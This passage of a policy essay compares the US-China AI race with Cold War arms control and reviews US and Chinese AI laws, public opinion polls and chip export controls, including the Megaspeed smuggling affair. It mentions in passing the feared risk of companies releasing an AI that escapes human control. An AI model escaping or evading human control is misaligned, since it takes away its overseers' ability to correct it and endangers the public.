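Researchers disagree about the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, fears for sovereignty and American domestic politics. Even a fairer offer might have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The problem of who goes first applies directly to AI. If Washington asked China to stop while American models were ahead, Beijing would have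 reason to see the request as a new Baruch Plan.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 of these missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign.

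The two governments had no agreement that let either check the other's missiles. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The missile gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

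Haydn Belfield and a co-author argue in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* that governments that react to exaggerated claims can build weapons that don't suit their real situation. Officials hear similar claims about AI, such as Altman's reported warning in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". But intelligence analysts can also underestimate a rival. American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

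### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow and to deliver its messages promptly to their leaders. The link used teleprinters, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The agreement was titled a "memorandum of understanding", but it was binding.

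Compliance was easy to check because operators sent regular test messages and would notice if the hotline failed. After the recent scare, both governments understood why they needed the link, and neither had to give up a weapon to get it. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline didn't slow the arms build-up, but neither government had expected it to.

A ban on nuclear tests was harder because each side wanted proof that the other was complying. Earthquake sensors couldn't always tell an underground explosion from a natural tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, and inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere,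 in space and under water, which they could check from a distance, and continued to allow underground tests.

### The first limits on missiles, 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement, reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years at about what each country had built or was building. Limiting defences made sense because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

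Each country checked the other mainly with its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide missiles from them, and a joint commission discussed suspected violations. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so neither country was agreeing to stay behind. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

The system detected at least one serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 Moscow admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The United States lawfully withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

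### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty does not require inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

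The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was possible partly because Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 and many officers doubted their military value. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Defectors revealed much of the programme after 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

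### Which precedents transfer to AI

The Cold War is the strongest historical argument for racing. The United States and its allies kept a technological lead, and the Soviet Union collapsed without a world war. Some of the best arms agreements followed a show of strength. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the two superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of such weapons and to allow inspectors on each other's territory. Some give more credit for that agreement to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, is also a good reason to doubt promises that nobody can check.

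The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the same period to argue for détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on AI arms control. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war before they began to limit their weapons. The peaceful outcome is weak evidence that racing was safe, because nobody knows how often the same policies would have ended in disaster.

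The hotline is the easiest precedent to follow, because it requires little trust and neither side has to reveal much. Lonergan therefore treats the AI incident channel agreed in 2026 as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. Such a channel can help leaders handle an accident or a false report, but it does not limit what companies build.

The 1963 test ban and the 1972 limits restricted things the other side could observe, and binding rules on AI could do the same. For AI, this probably means restricting large data centres and chips rather than the models themselves. If governments capped chips alone, developers would likely put more effort into getting better models out of each chip, just as missile designers fitted more warheads to each launcher after 1972. AI limits would therefore need frequent revision, which a short-term agreement with a standing commission would allow more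 easily than a permanent cap.

The political bargain of 1972 applies less well to AI. Each superpower accepted that the other could destroy it, and limits helped preserve that mutual vulnerability. Daley points out that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint, because it might give one country a lasting monopoly. The leader would have little reason to give up its chance at that monopoly. That could change if both governments doubted that a lead would last, or if they feared a disaster enough to turn the race into an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back.

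Of the Cold War arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention covers the technology most like AI. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same data centre can serve a hospital or train a hacking model. A sweeping ban on dangerous AI without inspections could fail as the convention did, with one country obeying and the other working behind a civilian front.

Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is expanding its arsenal, and Perry World House doubts that a system built for two superpowers can suit three. Its researchers are more hopeful about agreements on military AI, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for a deal to stay relevant for years. That reasoning doesn't extend to frontier models, which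 companies can replace within months. By comparison, Washington and Moscow took 26 years after the Baruch Plan to agree on their first limits on long-range missiles.

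## How the race argument shapes AI law in both countries

Any treaty limiting AI companies would depend on domestic law. In the United States, opponents of such laws usually argue that they slow American developers and so help China. Politicians and companies have used this argument against state bills, a presidential order and even a voluntary review, with mixed success.

### From SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

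California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. That August, OpenAI told Wiener that the rules should be federal because AI mattered so much for American competitiveness and national security. Other opponents raised objections that did not depend on competition with China, saying the bill would drive start-ups out of California and discourage open-weight releases. Elon Musk, who owns a lab that competes with OpenAI, supported the bill.

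California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence that the race argument decided the outcome.

The link is clearer in Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed a replacement intended to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri notes. The following week David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. Obviously not." China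 had had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but they dealt mostly with public content, so Sacks was right that it had no close equivalent to Biden's order.

Congress then considered limiting the states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said America should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The House passed a budget bill that month that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban warned that a patchwork of state rules would let China win the race. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the Senate vote is a large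 exception.

Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes the plan's opening claim that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. But it also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, so the administration used race language to support some guardrails as well as to remove others.

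In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It links American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains", according to the text in Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order*. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

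### The order Trump called off and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Officials then drafted an order under which developers could give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The government and the developer would also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to fix their systems before the public got access.

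Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. In the same remarks, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he praised AI for creating jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker".

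Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Semafor reported that opponents also found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) notes that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the voluntary framework. He now argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a later government might make the review mandatory. He was partly right about cooperation, because leading labs had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release.

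OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures wanted a stricter one, with compulsory testing and government approval before release.

Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on June 2. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies had also warned that the White House couldn't put off a decision forever while models grew more powerful. The leaked May draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, can be compared with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

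| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out compulsory licensing | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Commerce Department's role | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the commerce secretary and the institute's head |
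| Mention of China | None | None |

Some press reports made the change look bigger than it was. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited Sacks with securing a voluntary framework, but the May draft was already voluntary. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm called the two versions "practically the same document." CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, however, reported that Sacks considered the shorter window "a game changer" because labs could take part without delaying their releases.

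At most, the China argument explains a 12-day delay and the loss of up to 60 days of government access. It can't explain the lack of a compulsory review, since the May draft didn't contain one. Even the delay may have had other causes. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and others told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Meta and Musk's company also had commercial reasons to dislike delays. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese labs too, yet they supported the order. China was about as much of a rival on June 2 as on May 21, so pressure from Trump's aides and the shorter window probably better explain the change of mind.

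Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, accept that a 90-day wait for review is "a real cost in a fast-moving race". If the American lead is four months, 90 days is about three-quarters of it and 30 days about a quarter. But a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one, and Chinese labs can't distil a model they can't yet use. A longer review would therefore have delayed sales and useful applications more than research. It could also have created a queue, since companies had recently released six models in three months and the government has few testers.

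Dropping the June order would not have kept the government out of AI. Kahn reported that the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, without any published procedure. The framework that followed the order is not public either, because the White House decided to share it only with companies that might take part (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the review is too weak to matter or as burdensome as its critics feared.

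### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that extra speed helps national security more than the safety that oversight would bring. For the sake of argument, Abiri accepts that a race exists and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. It would help only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and faster, less regulated development makes the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong, and that each government's retreat from regulation leaves both countries more exposed.

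Abiri addresses whether leads last by citing Stanford's figures for the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on the voting site Arena, and from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri attributes this to the quick spread of ideas and a steep drop in the cost of running a model of a given ability.

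Such percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but estimates in months also suggest a short lead. Supporters of deregulation can reply that a short lead makes delay riskier, because a three-month review could erase a two-month lead but not a one-year lead. They can also argue that automated AI research might make even a brief lead permanent, a possibility that Abiri's evidence doesn't rule out.

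Most of Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow innovation comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, and those companies won approval 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines for the regulator and let it charge companies fees. Abiri also cites a finding, from an analysis of 58 studies, that environmental rules encourage innovation.

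The drug example shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster. But 9.9 months is longer than the highest published estimate of America's lead in autumn 2026, so an AI review of that length could erase a company's whole lead in released products. Abiri also gives examples of costly rules, including American banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses. How much a rule slows developers depends on its design. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, while a licence requirement can delay a finished product for months.

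On security, Abiri argues that loosely governed AI would help propagandists and hackers now, later make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually lead companies to release AGI that nobody could control. Rivals would soon have the same abilities, so the country that rushed would gain little. The opposing case is that American armed forces and network defenders need the best models before China has them, and that American law can't make Chinese developers careful. Anthropic's Mythos model gives some support to both views. An American company had it first, which gave American defenders time to find and repair flaws, but they had that time only because Anthropic chose to hold back a general release.

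Abiri's argument is strongest against abandoning oversight altogether, but few companies openly ask for that. OpenAI and Google told the White House in 2025 that they wanted federal rules in place of state ones, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government. A politician could agree with Abiri that some regulation improves security and still oppose a particular bill because its burdens outweigh the protection it offers.

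### American rules that passed anyway

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder California bill, SB 53. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down.

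New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month Trump signed his order against state AI laws. From January 1, 2027, the act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

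These laws rely on disclosure, incident reports and audits, so developers don't have to wait for permission to release a model. This makes it harder to argue that the laws help China. The race argument may have shaped American regulation more than it prevented it, although SB 1047's critics had other reasons to want a lighter bill. Some companies have come to accept state laws. Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was promoting them with the White House's approval, despite the December order. A company that expects to be regulated may prefer similar rules in several states to different rules in each.

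The federal government still prefers voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, it announced the White House Accord with leading AI companies, and Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

The accord's four commitments had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*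 (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Missing one of these dates would not in itself break the law, although American regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The accord also includes measures that a compulsory law might, such as outside audits. Trump had worried in May that a voluntary review could make America lose its lead, but four months later he accepted a broader set of promises. Because these promises are voluntary, companies can withdraw if they start to fall behind.

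### China's compulsory rules

China has regulated generative AI more directly than the American federal government has. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a service that can influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The services must also uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample should be acceptable. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered, according to figures Abiri cites.

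Since September 2025, companies have also had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for these labels. The rules are mainly about political control, fraud and false information. They do much less about the dangers that concern American safety researchers, such as a model that escapes human control.

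There is some evidence that competition has loosened Chinese rules. The draft of the 2023 measures would have required approval for every service before launch and made companies ensure that AI output was true and accurate. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

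Officials' motive is harder to establish because Beijing debates its rules in private. Abiri infers it from speeches and successive drafts and acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. Officials also had domestic reasons to help the industry in 2023, when economic growth was weak. They kept the content controls even though these slowed Chinese companies. Baidu, for example, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE for about six months during its security assessment, though most leading models later cleared the process within weeks. If officials do use the race to relax rules, they have relaxed procedures much more than political censorship.

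### Does race language change public opinion?

The most relevant experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Three randomly chosen groups then each read a different short news article, and a fourth read nothing more. One article argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third warned of the same risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

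Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead made little difference. Support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for competing with it, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people therefore saw no conflict between the two.

However, everyone in the experiment read about an arms race, including the group that saw no article. The results can therefore be used to compare arguments about a race, but not to show what happens when people hear race language for the first time. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation rather than regulation, and the experiment took place four years before ChatGPT's release.

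A more recent experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people to compare regulatory proposals whose features varied. On average they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. The experiment didn't test the effect of describing AI development as a race, so neither study can show whether such language lowers support for AI regulation. A better test would describe the same bill to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that it might help China catch up.

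Ordinary polls can't separate the effect of race language from people's existing views, but they show that many Americans want both leadership and rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Similarly, 72% of the 2,000 Americans RAND surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew also found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although most comparisons of models put American companies ahead.

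In April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. But when the Future of Life Institute polled Republicans in May, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so it has an interest in that result, and its questions didn't ask people to weigh safety against a Chinese lead.

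## Export controls on chips and limits on models

Opponents of American rules for AI developers have often cited the race with China. But the race has also produced the strictest American rules on AI, the export controls on chips, which have strong support in both parties. "Losing this race is not an option," the Republican senator Tim Scott said on December 3, 2026, opening a hearing on chip smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American AI except people like Nvidia's chief executive and "his friends in the Trump administration" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

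### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. It rates a chip mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives roughly the same TPP.

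The strictest control applies to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also applies to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP divided by their area in square millimetres is 5.92 or higher. Without this second test, a company could sell many small chips that each fell below the limit, and customers could link them together. A lower tier covers some weaker chips.

Sellers must apply for a licence to send covered chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the bureau usually presumes that it will refuse. Since November 2023 they have also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in those countries, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. The bureau reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

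American export controls also apply to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can cover a chip made abroad if its manufacturer used American technology. Washington can therefore restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan for Huawei, even though the chips never pass through the United States.

Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chip-making machines and has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it. A month later, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened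 the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. Analysts had recently found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor.

### From the A100 to the H200

The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the similar H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A year after the first controls, the bureau closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by dropping the condition on data exchange.

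Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold for the lower tier. It was poor at training large models, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running them.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block sales to China. It also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

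The administration was less consistent about sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The following month, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits. It also capped the volume of each product sent to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

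| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Halted in April 2025, licences available again from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of refusal |

Within nine months, the government went from blocking the H20 to considering sales of a chip with nearly seven times its processing performance. Officials had also changed their aim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, which required keeping good chips out of China. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology.

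### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 anywhere could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that position in 2014, before anyone trained large language models.

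The new rule restricts such rentals indirectly. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate.

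The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined total processing performance of about 32 million, well above the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for modest research or to serve some customers, but the supplier of a cluster on DeepSeek's scale would need a licence. Dividing the work among several buildings wouldn't help much, because data centres networked to operate as one are counted together.

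The requirement also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. An operator that bought chips for European customers may need a licence if it later wants to rent them to Alibaba. Suppliers have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

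The second main change is a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

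Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt. This protects an important commercial use, but the same chips can train a language model, so someone will have to check what customers run on them.

According to Morrison Foerster's account of the published text, the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on November 16 and both licence requirements took effect on November 19, although ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately on November 16. Johnson reported that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. In Morrison Foerster's account, the 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected Chinese and other companies, and end on February 17, 2027. Certain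 shipments already on their way received 30 days. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and the bureau may revise the rule afterwards.

The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, which Washington had never enforced. Washington thus tightened its limits on chips while removing its only export control written specifically for frontier models.

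### The Megaspeed affair

The rule appeared four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed rents Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The old rules allowed such rentals but prohibited shipping the chips to China without a licence, which American officials suspect Megaspeed of doing.

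Most of the serious claims remain allegations. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) cites a New York Times report that American intelligence agencies believed the former executive, Alice Huang, had passed information to Beijing. She is not related to Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the spying claims "unsubstantiated". Singapore had investigated her the year before and found too little evidence of a crime, though it suspected her of giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. Megaspeed has denied there is evidence of illegal exports.

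Jensen Huang admitted being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on November 12, 2026. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, a day after Trump called for his return. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In a statement to Congress, Huang denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips and said he didn't believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

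On December 8, the Justice Department charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with helping Megaspeed send Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that he financed servers and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. They added the charges to a case they had opened in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw and others. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department describes Shao as a fugitive (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). No court has yet ruled on whether the chips were sent to China.

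The affair probably hastened the remote access rule but didn't prompt it. The House had already passed a bill to cover remote access, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that officials had been working on the rule before Huang's exit. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, nonetheless called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

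The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also oddly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. In their defence, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

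On the day the rule came out, Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Asked about the dispute between the two departments, he suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, concern about relations with China had delayed the rule.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and shortages

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme in the case that now includes Megaspeed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed*. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000 to $400,000, that money would have bought about 50,000 to 67,000 chips.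 If prosecutors prove their case, estimates near the bottom of the range will look too low.

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The indictments since then have made that claim hard to defend for the industry as a whole, although they don't show that Nvidia knew of any particular scheme.

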